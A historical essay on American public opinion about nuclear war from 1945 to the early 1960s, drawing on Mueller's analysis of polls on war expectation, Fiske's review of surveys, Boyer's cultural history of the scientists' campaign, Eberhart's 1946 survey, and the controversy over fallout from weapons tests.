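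Mueller then fitted an equation to the 160 results. At first it included only the length of time named in the question, which accounted for 70 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.70) because more people expect a war within ten years than within one. The equation gave an average of about 15 percent of people expecting war within six months, 39 percent within five years and 62 percent within ten. When Mueller added the newspaper scores and the effect of the Korean War, R² rose to 0.90 and the equation's typical error fell from about 11 percentage points to about 7.

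Most of the 0.90 figure comes from the wording of the questions, so it doesn't mean that the news explained nine-tenths of the public's fear. The news and the Korean War together account for two-thirds of what the wording left unexplained. Even that share probably makes the equation look somewhat better than it is, because Mueller tried scores of equations before settling on this one, polls taken close together tend to resemble each other, and he often counted two questions from one survey as separate results. He acknowledged the last two problems and, as a precaution, kept only effects much larger than their margin of error, with one exception.

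Belligerence had the largest effect on expectations of war. The best predictor was both sides' total belligerence in the two months before a poll. Totals for one month or four months would have predicted almost as well, but a full year's total did worse. Western belligerence in the last ten days before a poll raised expectations further, but Soviet belligerence in those days did not. Mueller suggests that Americans found their own side's moves easier to interpret. Western belligerence four to twelve months before a poll had a slight effect, and it was the only factor he kept that was not statistically significant.

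Soviet conciliation lowered expectations of war only if it lasted. The measure of it that best predicted expectations covered the four months before a poll. Conciliatory moves in the last ten days before a poll went with slightly higher expectations of war, which Mueller attributed to suspicion. He could not isolate the effect of Western conciliation, because the West tended to make offers in the same months as it made threats. Unemployment made no difference to expectations of war.

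The Korean War raised expectations of war beyond what the newspaper scores accounted for, by about 14 points from June 1950 until March 1953, when the prospects for peace improved, and by about 7 points from then until the armistice. In Mueller's equation, expectations fall by another 6 points over the next nine years, and the shape of the curve implies that half of that fall came in roughly the first two.

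Sudden jumps, including the highest peaks of 1950, faded much faster. One poll happened to be under way in late November 1950, as China entered the Korean War in force. Thirty-seven percent of the people interviewed from 24 to 27 November expected a world war within two years, compared with 58 percent of those interviewed over the next five days.

Mueller's results are good evidence that Americans' expectations followed news of confrontation over the previous few months, but much weaker evidence that they followed the actual danger. He says he wanted to measure events as the public saw them. Western belligerence scored 50 percent higher than Soviet belligerence on average, but he doubts that the West was really that much more belligerent, since newspapers paid more attention to the White House than to the Kremlin. His equation also leaves out the size of the arsenals and the chance of an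 accident. If either had grown during a quiet year, the newspaper scores would not have shown it, and the public might not have noticed.

### Who the pessimists were

People with less schooling were more likely to expect war soon. Outside the Korean War years, Mueller estimates that 26 percent of the college-educated expected a war within five years, compared with 34 percent of those who had finished their education at high school and 42 percent of those with only grade school. For periods of ten years or more, the gap shrank and sometimes reversed. College graduates were about as likely as everyone else to expect a war eventually, but they expected it later. The Korean War raised their expectations by 19 points, compared with 13 for the grade-school group. They also seem to have remembered events for longer, since events more than four months old affected their answers but hardly affected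 those of people with only grade school.

Answers also depended on temperament. In the late 1940s Paul Sheatsley, a survey researcher, noticed that many people expected both a world war and a major depression within two years, though one might well rule out the other. Mueller compared the answers to hundreds of other questions and likewise found that people who were gloomy about war were gloomy about the economy too. So a poll on war partly measures how many people in the sample generally expect bad news. That share probably doesn't change much from month to month, so it affects the level of the series more than its movements.

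People who expected war tended to be hawks, while those who did not tended to support arms limits and compromise. The second group disliked the hydrogen bomb and wanted an international agreement to restrict it, but they were also more inclined to think that its existence made war less likely. A high figure for war expectation is therefore often a sign of hawkish opinion rather than support for the peace movement.

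### How much depends on the wording

Pollsters could shift these figures a long way by changing a few words. In the spring of 1976 the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago asked half its sample whether they expected the United States to fight in "a war" within ten years, and 57 percent said yes. When it asked the other half about "a world war", 43 percent said yes. Early pollsters had often asked only about "another war". Mueller assumes that before 1950 everyone took this to mean something like the two world wars, but after Korea and then Vietnam people could also think of a smaller kind of war.

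Offering a hopeful alternative lowered the figures even more. In the mid-1940s the Roper poll asked whether there would probably be another big war in the next 25 to 30 years or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people expected war on that question than on the plain question about the next ten years. In late 1959 Gallup asked people to pick from a list the things they thought would happen within the next twenty years. Fewer people picked an atomic war between Russia and America than expected a world war within five years when Gallup asked in the usual way. But it made little difference whether interviewers asked about five years directly or asked about a shorter period first.

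The number of years a question covers also affects the results, as Mueller's first step showed. In a Gallup poll around New Year 1955, 11 percent expected a world war within one year and 50 percent within five. Although both figures describe the same people in the same week, a writer could cite the first to portray the country as calm or the second to portray it as frightened.

Mueller concluded that nobody could say precisely how many Americans thought a world war was imminent. The polls could show change, but only if the question stayed the same, which rules out many comparisons with later polls. In September 1961, 53 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years. Pew Research Center's *World War III and Nuclear Terrorism* (2010) found that 58 percent expected one by 2050. Because the later question covered forty years, the higher figure is weak evidence that Americans were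 more afraid in 2010 than during the Berlin crisis.

Polls also find more people concerned about nuclear war than expecting it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a survey from November 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, in which 69 percent of Americans were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war in the next five years. In Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans*, from October 2024, 32 percent thought one likely within three years. The polls differ in date, sample and time span, which must explain some of the gap. But people can also consistently be somewhat concerned about a war they think unlikely, especially if it would kill most of the people they know.

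### Grim beliefs, little worry and almost no action

The best summary of the evidence on worry and action is *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, by the psychologist Fiske (1986). She reviewed more than 50 studies of Americans from 1945 onwards, mostly surveys with a few experiments on students. She examined beliefs, feelings and actions separately and found that they did not match.

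People's beliefs about nuclear war were grim and, in her reading, had hardly changed in forty years. People described such a war in much the same way in 1954 and 1982, mostly as general ruin, and they said more about buildings and cities than about human suffering. They thought it was fairly unlikely in the next ten years. Their answers differed little by age, sex, income, education or politics.

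Her claim of stability holds better for what people imagined than for whether they expected it to happen. The share expecting a world war within five years changed fourfold between 1951 and 1959, and comparing one survey from the 1950s with one from the 1980s misses such swings. Polls from her own decade also did not all find that people thought war unlikely. According to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Gallup found at the end of 1983 that 52 percent of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. By 1989 the figure was 29 percent.

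Fiske found one major change in belief as nuclear arsenals grew. The share of people who rated their own chance of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the early 1980s. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that 52 percent gave that answer in a Gallup poll a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. Fiske thinks people had lost faith in protection because they believed the Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited. The larger arsenals also made the gloomier answer more realistic.

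In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the armed forces could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and people talked about morale, food and transport after an attack. Many of the 76 percent who expected a world war in 1951 must therefore have expected the country to survive it. Expecting a terrible war is very different from believing, as Cousins and Russell did, that humanity's survival was at stake.

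People's feelings about nuclear war were much milder than their beliefs about it. When interviewers asked what emotions it brought to mind, the typical person mentioned fear, terror or sadness. But most people seldom thought about it, worried relatively little and did nothing about it. In the 1980s, 77 percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, yet very few wrote letters, signed petitions, gave money or joined an organisation. The few who were even modestly active differed from other people less in their opinion of nuclear war than in how often they thought about it and in their belief that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who store food and build shelters, tended to think that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that they could live through it. They rated war as fairly likely and reported little worry.

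Most of Fiske's evidence on worry and action dates from the 1980s, so it is less certain that people worried as little in 1951 or 1961. Around 1961, Gallup asked whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook on life or their plans. Lyons reports that 30 percent described a general dread or fear, 17 percent mentioned fallout shelters and 11 percent said it was hard to plan for the future. She presents these as shares of all Americans, but Gallup may have counted only those who said they had been affected. Either way, Gallup prompted people to talk about their fears and did not measure how often they thought about them.

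### The comparison with cancer

Fiske opens by comparing the average American facing nuclear war to a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend seldom thinks about it, believes she cannot change her odds and goes on with her normal life. Some people call her brave, and others say she is in denial.

In a survey in Pittsburgh, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and most expected to die if it happened. Treating death as certain makes the chance of dying in a nuclear war one in three as well. Fiske remarks that most people would be very upset by a medical diagnosis with comparable odds, so their calm about nuclear war looks puzzling.

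The figure is rough. A similar survey in Chicago put the chance of war at one in two, but "poor" odds of survival are not zero. If people who said "poor" meant a two-in-three chance of dying, the result is 22 percent with the Pittsburgh figure and 33 percent with the Chicago one. About 70 percent of people answered "poor", but that share doesn't show how small a chance of survival each of them had in mind.

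Timing weakens the comparison more. A cancer diagnosis usually concerns the next few years, while a lifetime may mean another forty. A one-in-three risk spread evenly over forty years is about 1 percent a year, but over five years it is about 8 percent a year. People may worry less about the slower risk without refusing to face it. But a 1 percent annual chance of being killed is still a good reason to care, so timing explains only part of the calm.

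Fiske's explanation is that people felt powerless. Worry is useful if it leads to action that helps, and most Americans did not believe that anything they did would make nuclear war less likely. She argues that if they were right, their inaction was not irrational. Others spoke of denial or psychic numbing, Robert Jay Lifton's term for the deadening of feeling that lets people live with a threat too large to face. Fiske warned that researchers who worried about nuclear war themselves could too easily assume that everyone else was just as worried underneath. Her argument explains inaction more convincingly than it explains a lack of worry, because people often worry about things they cannot change.

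### What films changed, and what people did with their money

Scores of studies compared people before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*, or viewers with non-viewers. Viewers and non-viewers alike thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film, and the effect faded within weeks. Viewers became gloomier about food, medical care and their own survival. But the studies found essentially no change in how likely people thought nuclear war was or in what they wanted the government to do. A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had similar results. Films and press coverage can therefore make people think about nuclear war more often for a time without making them think it more likely, which is a reason for caution in assuming that the monster films and shelter stories of the 1950s made people expect war.

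In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) found a related pattern in more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988. Public attitudes to arms control were fairly stable, but public attention to it came in short, uneven bursts. People who rely only on headlines can mistake these bursts for changes in opinion.

Fiske looked for action in politics and in preparations for survival, but fear can also affect ordinary decisions. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who expressed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money. That makes sense if they doubted they would live to spend the money. But the surveys compared different people at about the same time, so something else about the fearful, such as the general pessimism that Sheatsley and Mueller found, may explain the result.

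### Gaps in the record

Nearly all of these figures describe Americans, so they cannot show whether people in Britain, Japan or the Soviet Union felt the same way, or at the same times. In their standard questions, pollsters asked about war but never about whether the present generation would settle humanity's future. People who expected a war could hold almost any view of what would come after it.

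There is also less polling evidence from quiet periods. Fiske notes that the number of surveys on nuclear war rose and fell with public interest, as measured by the number of magazine articles on the subject. Polls are missing or scarce for some tense periods too. Mueller found none on war expectation between April 1958 and May 1959, a period that includes the landing of American troops in Lebanon, and virtually none for the Cuban missile crisis.

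After 1963 pollsters almost stopped asking about world war, perhaps because the public had lost interest too. Gallup's five-year series, the longest measure of nuclear dread, therefore barely covers the years when dread is supposed to have faded. The version Smith prints has only one reading after April 1963, from June 1965.

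## Fear of atomic attack, 1945 to 1953

To learn how people reacted to the news of Hiroshima, historians have turned to editorials, sermons, letters and songs, since polls on whether people expected a war are of little help. The standard history of this material is Paul Boyer's *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). Boyer, a University of Wisconsin historian, described a burst of fear in August 1945, followed by a campaign in which atomic scientists used fear to win support for international control of the bomb. By 1950, he wrote, the obsession with the bomb's horror had given way to "diminished cultural attention and uneasy acquiescence" in the aim of staying ahead of the Soviet Union (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Boyer also thought the campaign had helped bring about the arms race its leaders wanted to prevent. That claim is harder to establish, and a 1946 survey gives some reason to doubt it.

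### The first weeks

Boyer shows in *Fallout* (1998), a collection of his essays, that fear of the bomb appeared within hours of President Truman's announcement on 6 August 1945. That evening the radio announcer H. V. Kaltenborn told his listeners that the country might have created a Frankenstein, and that an enemy could soon use an improved bomb against them. The next day the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* wrote that science might have left a ruined earth "to the ants". On 8 August the *Milwaukee Journal* printed a map of the city with Hiroshima's rings of destruction drawn over it. John Haynes Holmes, a New York minister on holiday in Maine, wrote that he had grown cold at the news because he knew that "the final crisis in human history" had come.

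Newspapers and magazines of opposite politics imagined much the same aftermath of atomic war. The conservative *Chicago Tribune* described survivors hiding in caves, and the liberal *New Republic* described scattered remnants of humanity on the edge of civilisation. Six days after the announcement of the atomic bomb, Patricia Munk, a mother who had just come home from hospital with her second son, wrote that she had spent most of the time since in or near tears. She felt that her boys would live their whole lives on a keg of dynamite.

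None of these people could have been in immediate danger, since no other country had the bomb. They feared a future war, while most Americans were pleased with how the last one had ended. In polls that autumn, about 85 percent approved of the atomic bombings. In *Paul Boyer, Fallout*, a 1998 interview in The Daily Cardinal, Boyer attributed this mixture of fear and approval to the bomb's association with victory over Japan. Some of the attention to the bomb was not fearful. By 1947 the Manhattan telephone directory listed 45 companies, including one that sold underwear, with "atomic" in their names.

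### How the scientists used fear

In the autumn of 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb began to campaign through groups such as the Federation of American Scientists and the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. From March 1946 their main cause was the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the State Department proposal for international control that Baruch revised before he took it to the United Nations. Few voters were likely to study a scheme for managing uranium mines out of interest, so the campaigners appealed to their wish to stay alive. They described what an atomic war would do to their listeners' own city, and warned that other countries would soon have the bomb and that no defence against it existed. They then presented international control as the only way to survive and expected frightened voters to demand it from Washington.

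Some atomic scientists openly tried to frighten the public. One veteran of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, said in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could be relied on, because audiences yawned at anything else. The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised a speaker to scare people a little and "incidentally" give them some science. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio station described an imaginary attack after which troops sealed off the city and nobody buried the dead.

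Popular magazines published accounts of imaginary atomic explosions. In 1947 *Reader's Digest* printed one in which 389,101 New Yorkers were dead or missing within six weeks, some of them crushed in the panic and some shot as looters. One of its editors then asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, to help with a similar article. The editor wanted it to be as sensational as the facts allowed because he thought fear was probably necessary to overcome public apathy.

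The campaign for international control focused on the danger to American cities and treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki mainly as warnings. One supporter asked the pacifist A. J. Muste to tone down his criticism of the bombing of Hiroshima because it was distracting people from the political task. Boyer thinks this focus made it harder for Americans to take in what had happened to the two Japanese cities.

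Several people objected at the time to the campaigners' use of fear. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. The critic Lewis Mumford predicted in 1946 that the more loudly the campaigners warned people, the less people would listen. David Lilienthal, who had helped write the control plan and later became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1947 that frightened people could not think. He had his own reasons for saying so, since his agency was promoting atomic energy as a future source of power and medical cures. The federal government and the press worked hard to spread this more cheerful message. In a 1948 Gallup poll, 61 percent of college-educated Americans thought atomic energy would do more good than harm in the long run.

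Another objection was that the campaign frightened Americans rather than the Soviet leadership. Time's *Cult of Doom* reported a speech, made before the hydrogen bomb had been built, which argued that lurid descriptions of atomic war would not scare Russia's rulers into restraint. Men who could be frightened by words, the speaker said, did not become rulers of that kind. International control required Soviet consent, but frightened Americans could appeal only to their own congressmen.

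### What other Americans said in 1946

In the middle of this campaign, a committee of the Social Science Research Council arranged a study of public opinion about the bomb. Interviewers questioned people in June and August 1946, before and after American forces exploded two atomic bombs among surplus warships at Bikini Atoll in July. Eberhart (1947) described the findings in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

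The study combined ordinary polling with longer interviews in which people explained their answers, and Eberhart's article relies mostly on the interviews. The interviews covered a broad range of adults, from college graduates to the one person in fourteen who had no radio and read neither newspapers nor magazines. She gives no sample size, so small differences between groups are weak evidence, but the margins in her main results are wide.

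By August 1946, 98 percent of Americans surveyed had heard of the atomic bomb, including some who had never heard of the United Nations. Almost nobody doubted its power. Many were surprised that the Bikini bombs had not sunk more ships, but they still regarded the bomb as a weapon in a class of its own. Interviewers asked how worried people in the country were about the bomb, and then, "How about yourself?" Half said they were not worried at all, many others said very little, and only a quarter said they were worried.

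Of the people who were not worried about the bomb, only one in seven gave a reason for thinking it did not threaten them, such as the American monopoly or the hope of a defence. A smaller group felt personally safe because they were old or lived far from any target. Most accepted that the bomb was dangerous but gave the reasons people give for ignoring any distant problem: worrying would not help, they were busy, or it was a matter for the government and the scientists. One, who was picking apples at a dollar a bushel, said of the bomb, "Let it come." Another compared it to living in earthquake country, where lying awake every night would do no good.

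People who worried and people who did not gave similar answers about the facts, though the calm ones were slightly more optimistic about how soon other countries would have the bomb and whether anyone could defend against it. Fiske found the same separation between grim beliefs and mild feelings in studies from the 1980s, and Eberhart's interviews are good evidence that it already existed in the first year after the war. Some people probably played down their worry to a stranger, but that would not explain why so many of them talked freely about the danger.

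Some of the campaigners' arguments had reached the public better than others. Only 7 percent of people thought other countries would take ten years or more to build a bomb, or would never build one. But only a quarter accepted that there was no defence, while well over a third believed that American scientists would devise one in time. These people reasoned that scientists, having invented the bomb, could also invent something to stop it.

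Even people who accepted the facts did not always draw the conclusion the campaigners wanted. Many said, a few minutes apart, that other countries would soon have the bomb and that peace was safer because nobody would dare to attack the only country that had it. Others took comfort from the bomb's destructiveness, since they thought no government would start a war in which both sides could use it. A speaker who described the horrors of atomic war to these people might have confirmed their belief that it would not happen.

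### Whose dread the editorials recorded

Eberhart's interviews seem to show much less fear than Boyer's editorials. Timing accounts for some of the difference. The strongest statements of fear date from the days after Hiroshima. Nobody carried out a survey like Eberhart's in the first week, and the first interviews took place ten months later, when a person who had been terrified in August could easily have returned to everyday concerns.

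More of the difference probably comes from who was writing. Editors, ministers and physicists followed world affairs for a living or from habit, and most Americans did not. Fewer than four in ten listened to radio programmes on world affairs, a small percentage read serious magazines on public questions, and a third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr wrote at the time that the apprehension was strongest among the "more sober and thoughtful" parts of the nation, and Boyer himself remarks that unease seemed greater among people higher in public life.

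People outside intellectual circles felt the dread too. Fred Kirby, a country singer in North Carolina, wrote "Atomic Power", a song about divine judgment and destruction, the day after he heard the news, and it was on *Billboard*'s list of country favourites for several weeks in early 1946. Boyer's father, a businessman with little interest in politics, underlined passages in a pamphlet from the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. A quarter of American adults was more than 20 million people, enough to sustain demand for a great many sermons and magazine articles. The cultural record is a fair guide to what this minority felt, but it is misleading when a historian takes it for the mood of the whole country, as Boyer comes close to doing when he writes that the prospect of annihilation "filled the nation's consciousness".

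Support for the campaigners' remedy was also weaker than it looked. *A Long March*, Weigel's (1987) history of the American peace movement, cites a 1946 Gallup poll in which 52 percent favoured national disarmament with an international police force and 24 percent opposed it. In Eberhart's survey, people likewise approved of international cooperation in general, and of the United Nations if they had heard of it. But they were overwhelmingly against giving the United Nations control of the bomb, which most took to mean handing the secret to foreigners. On specific questions they thought first of American security, and most did not trust the Soviet Union.

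### Why Boyer thinks the campaign misfired

After the Baruch Plan failed, many of the scientists were tired and discouraged, and in 1947 they began to leave politics. Boyer argues that they left a frightened public with nowhere to turn. If there was no prospect of abolishing the bomb, the natural way to feel safer was to have more and bigger bombs than anyone else. When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet test, the public overwhelmingly supported him.

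Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin* and one of the campaign's leaders, had reached a similar conclusion by January 1951. He thought scientists had left the American people "half-educated" by teaching them how terrible the bomb was without persuading them that negotiation was the best way to escape it. Scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational, he wrote, but had frightened many of them into "abject fear or blind hatred".

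Boyer goes further than Rabinowitch when he says that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War were "rooted in" the terror that the scientists had cultivated. The 1946 survey makes this hard to accept. Opposition to sharing control of the bomb was already overwhelming that summer, when the campaign for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was only a few months old, and most of those opposed to sharing control were not worried. They wanted to keep the bomb because they distrusted the Soviet Union and had great faith in American science. The communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948, the blockade of West Berlin and the Soviet atomic test then gave them more reason for distrust. Boyer acknowledges that Soviet policy and American anti-communism contributed to the scientists' loss of influence. The campaign probably failed to direct fear toward negotiation, and it may have strengthened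 support for a larger arsenal among those it did frighten. The evidence does not show that support for a larger arsenal would have been lower without the campaign.

Some historians judge the movement more favourably. It had one clear success in 1946, the McMahon Act, which put American atomic research under civilian control. Weigel counts this as an achievement, while Boyer says the act created only the appearance of civilian control. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Allan Winkler argues that the scientists permanently changed who took part in public policy. The organisations and the magazine they founded survived, and Winkler thinks these helped inspire later novels and films that reached a far larger audience. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the worldwide movement against the bomb, argues that public pressure helped keep governments from using it again. Nina Tannenwald gives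 antinuclear campaigners some credit for a taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Truman's conduct offers mixed support for the idea that the movement restrained him. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, he rejected his army secretary's proposal for a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. He said that the bomb was used to "wipe out women and children and unarmed people", and that he had to consider the effect on international relations. Wittner and Tannenwald have this kind of restraint in mind. But according to the diary of Henry Wallace, then a member of his cabinet, Truman had said much the same on 10 August 1945, when he stopped further atomic bombing because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people, including "all those kids". Truman felt this revulsion before the scientists began to campaign, though their movement may have helped it spread and last.

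### The Soviet bomb and the Korean War

When Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, Urey told reporters, according to Time, that scientists were "never so sorry in our lives that we were so right". Michael Krepon's *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes another strong wave of fear across the country. It also records that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build a bomb. The people Eberhart described had made a more accurate estimate.

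Scientists might have mounted a second campaign, but they were divided over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi opposed it, while Edward Teller pressed for it. Galison and Bernstein's *In any light* describes the debate between October 1949 and January 1950 as fierce but largely secret, so ordinary citizens had little chance to take part before Truman decided. The Emergency Committee disbanded by the end of 1950.

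The movement for world government collapsed at about the same time. The United World Federalists, its largest organisation, had 659 chapters and 40,000 paying members in 1949. Seventeen state legislatures had passed resolutions in favour of world government, but sixteen had repealed them by 1951. Cord Meyer, who had led the Federalists, went to work for the Central Intelligence Agency. Weigel notes that historians of the peace movement often call the early 1950s its lowest point.

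The share of Americans who expected a world war peaked in these years, reaching 76 percent in a Gallup poll in March 1951. On 30 November 1950, days after China entered the Korean War in force, Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb had always been under "active consideration". The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to talk him out of using it. Mueller connected the sudden jump in war expectation at this time with the Chinese attack, but some of it may have been a response to Truman's remark.

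Americans could expect war and still protest little against the bomb, because people protest against what they think is causing the danger. Those who later marched against the bomb believed that the weapons themselves might cause a catastrophe. In 1951 most Americans who expected a war expected the Soviet Union or China to start it, and they saw the atomic bomb as their country's best protection. In August 1950, 28 percent favoured using it in Korea. About a year after China entered the war, slightly more than half supported dropping atomic bombs on "military targets" there. The phrase "military targets" probably made agreeing easier, so the true rise may have been smaller. Still, fear of war was leading many people to support using the bomb. In the 1951 country song "Advice to Joe", Roy Acuff asked Stalin whether he had anywhere to hide when the atomic bombs began to fall.

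Truman did not use the bomb in Korea. American opinion can hardly have stopped him, since public support for using it was growing. Attlee's visit suggests that pressure from allies mattered more. Truman's private feelings were less steady than his policy. In two 1952 memoranda, apparently written for himself, he drafted ultimatums that threatened to destroy the cities of China and the Soviet Union. Boyer agrees with another historian that these expressed irritation more than policy.

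Those who did object to the bomb took a personal risk. Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against supposed communists in February 1950, and a call for disarmament could sound like support for the enemy. In 1951 federal prosecutors put the black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois on trial as an unregistered foreign agent because of his work for a group that circulated a petition against atomic weapons. The judge acquitted him, but by then the group had dissolved. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after hearings that Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* calls a "humiliating show trial". No one can say how many people kept quiet for this reason. Repression cannot fully explain the lack of protest, though, because the scientists had been drifting away since 1947, and the public had shown little interest in their remedy before that.

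Radiation later became a daily health concern, but it played only a small part in the fear of these years, partly because the American authorities had played down its effects. Wilfred Burchett, an Australian reporter, reached Hiroshima on 3 September 1945 and wrote in the London *Daily Express* that people uninjured by the blast were dying of an "atomic plague". Occupation officials denied the story and withdrew his press credentials, and the *New York Times* carried two long articles that dismissed reports of radiation sickness as Japanese propaganda. The truth about radiation sickness soon came out, but most Americans still imagined atomic war as blast and fire.

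According to Physics Today's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, the historian Spencer Weart dates the great rise in nuclear fear to the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, later than Boyer does. Eberhart's survey fits Weart's date better, since so few people were worried in 1946. The expectation of war fits neither date, because it peaked during the Korean War.

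## Fear of fallout and the campaign against testing, 1954 to 1962

Before 1954, Americans who feared the bomb mostly feared a future war. Fallout from weapons tests gave them something to fear in peacetime, and much of it came from their own government's bombs. In 1957 a reader of the *Deseret News* in Salt Lake City, downwind of the Nevada Test Site, wrote in a letter that the country had "all the conditions of that fearful war, with none of the causes" (quoted in Robey, *The Atomic American*, 2017).

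Fallout also exposed people who had felt fairly safe. In 1951 Gallup asked how safe people would feel in their own community during an atomic war, and 56 percent in larger cities said unsafe, compared with 44 percent in rural areas. Farmers could reasonably hope that the bombs would fall somewhere else, but fallout from tests landed on farms and reached city residents through their food.

### From Bikini to the milk supply

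Fallout from the Bikini test of March 1954 reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a fishing boat with 23 Japanese men aboard, about 85 miles from the explosion. White ash settled on the deck, and the crew developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, though Time's *The Atom* pointed out some years later that doctors were not certain fallout had killed him. Japan's fishing industry slumped because people were afraid to eat ocean fish.

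The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the American bombs, was also the public's main source of information about the risks of testing them. It kept most of its fallout data secret and issued statements that played down the danger. According to Robey, the prevailing mood in the national newspapers in 1954 and 1955 was frustration at not knowing whom to trust.

Over the next few years the fear centred on strontium-90, a product of splitting uranium or plutonium. It takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so it outlasts most other fallout. Because it behaves chemically like calcium, it passes from grass to cows to milk, and the body builds it into bone, where its radiation can cause bone cancer and leukaemia. In 1957 a Columbia University team reported in *Science* that children's growing bones held much higher concentrations than adults'. The next year a citizens' committee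 in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure the strontium in them. Each child who sent one in got a button that read "I gave my tooth to science".

Politicians were already arguing about contaminated milk during the 1956 presidential election, though Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, dates the appearance of strontium-90 in wheat and milk to 1959. The United States carried out 77 tests in the first ten months of 1958, before the moratorium began, slightly more than in the previous four years together. Britain and the Soviet Union also hurried to finish their tests. Fallout reached its highest level yet in 1959, the year after testing stopped, because debris in the stratosphere took months to come down. The Eisenhower Library's guide *Nuclear Testing* lists a March 1959 cabinet discussion of radiation in wheat. At the end of that August, the *Saturday Evening Post*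 printed the first half of the article "Fallout: The Silent Killer".

Pollsters did not regularly track worry about fallout, as Gallup did expectations of war. But press coverage and letters to editors suggest that alarm about fallout was near its height in August 1959, when the share of Americans expecting a world war was at its lowest point before the Berlin crisis.

### What the scientists disputed

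In 1956 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a heavy dose of radiation makes people sick quickly and often kills them, while a smaller dose raises their chance of cancer later in life. Its geneticists agreed that even the smallest dose can cause mutations that parents pass on to their children. The committee said too little was known to answer most other questions. Newspapers concentrated on the genetic warning, which applied to everyone who might have descendants. In *Effects of Radiation and Fallout*, a pamphlet for general readers, the geneticist Crow asked them to imagine a promising grandchild dying of leukaemia or bone cancer at 20.

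The public argument peaked in 1957. In April the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer condemned testing in a radio appeal broadcast in about fifty countries, but not the United States. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that tests exposed people to less radiation than cosmic rays did, and much less than medical X-rays did. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, claimed that 10,000 people had already died of leukaemia or fallen ill with it because of the tests.

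*Time*'s report that the figures showed practically no extra leukaemia or bone cancer was compatible with Pauling's estimate of 10,000 victims. About 2.8 billion people were alive in 1957, so 10,000 victims would have been one person in 280,000, far too few to show up in health statistics. Whether Pauling was right depended on whether the risk of cancer shrinks in proportion to the dose without ever reaching zero, which nobody could test directly. Defenders of testing usually gave the harm as a percentage, while critics gave the number of people harmed. Robey cites a letter to the *New York Times* in which a 0.2 percent rise in birth defects meant about 3,000 more affected children.

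In 1957 a committee of the Federation of American Scientists found little disagreement about the basic figures on fallout. It said that describing the hazard as either negligible or alarming was an oversimplification. It concluded that fallout deserved moderate weight in decisions about testing, but that governments should decide mainly on other grounds. That judgement has held up fairly well. United Nations scientists later estimated that fallout at its peak in 1963 added about 5 percent to the average person's natural radiation dose, though people near the test sites received far more.

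Some opponents of testing did not think the size of the risk mattered. William Evans of San Jose wrote to President Eisenhower that nobody would hold a lottery to choose even one victim for the test of any other new weapon. Libby's comparison with X-rays did not address this objection, because a patient agrees to an X-ray and expects to benefit from it.

### The campaign against testing

The largest response came from Japan, where housewives in the Suginami district of Tokyo started a petition against hydrogen bombs in the spring of 1954. By August 1955 the organisers had counted more than 30 million signatures, equal to about a third of the population. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded early in 1958, wanted the country to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. It became famous for its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston.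 A few thousand people joined the first march, and estimates for the rally that ended the 1960 march range from 60,000 to 100,000.

American campaigners asked for less. In June 1957 Pauling published a petition for a test ban signed by 2,000 scientists, and by January 1958 it had more than 9,000 signatures from around the world. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, announced itself in November 1957 with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that began "We are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed". Norman Cousins, one of its leaders, now offered frightened readers a more practical demand than world government. By the summer of 1958 SANE had about 25,000 members in 130 chapters, and in May 1960 thousands came to its rally in Madison Square Garden.

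Twenty-five thousand members was about one American in 7,000, but many more agreed with the campaign's main demand. In late 1959, according to Boyer, 77 percent of Americans wanted the moratorium on testing to continue. The moratorium was already in effect and applied to the Soviet Union too, so supporting it did not necessarily mean sympathizing with the peace movement. In polls before 1958, Americans had strongly opposed a unilateral halt but generally approved of an agreement that bound both sides.

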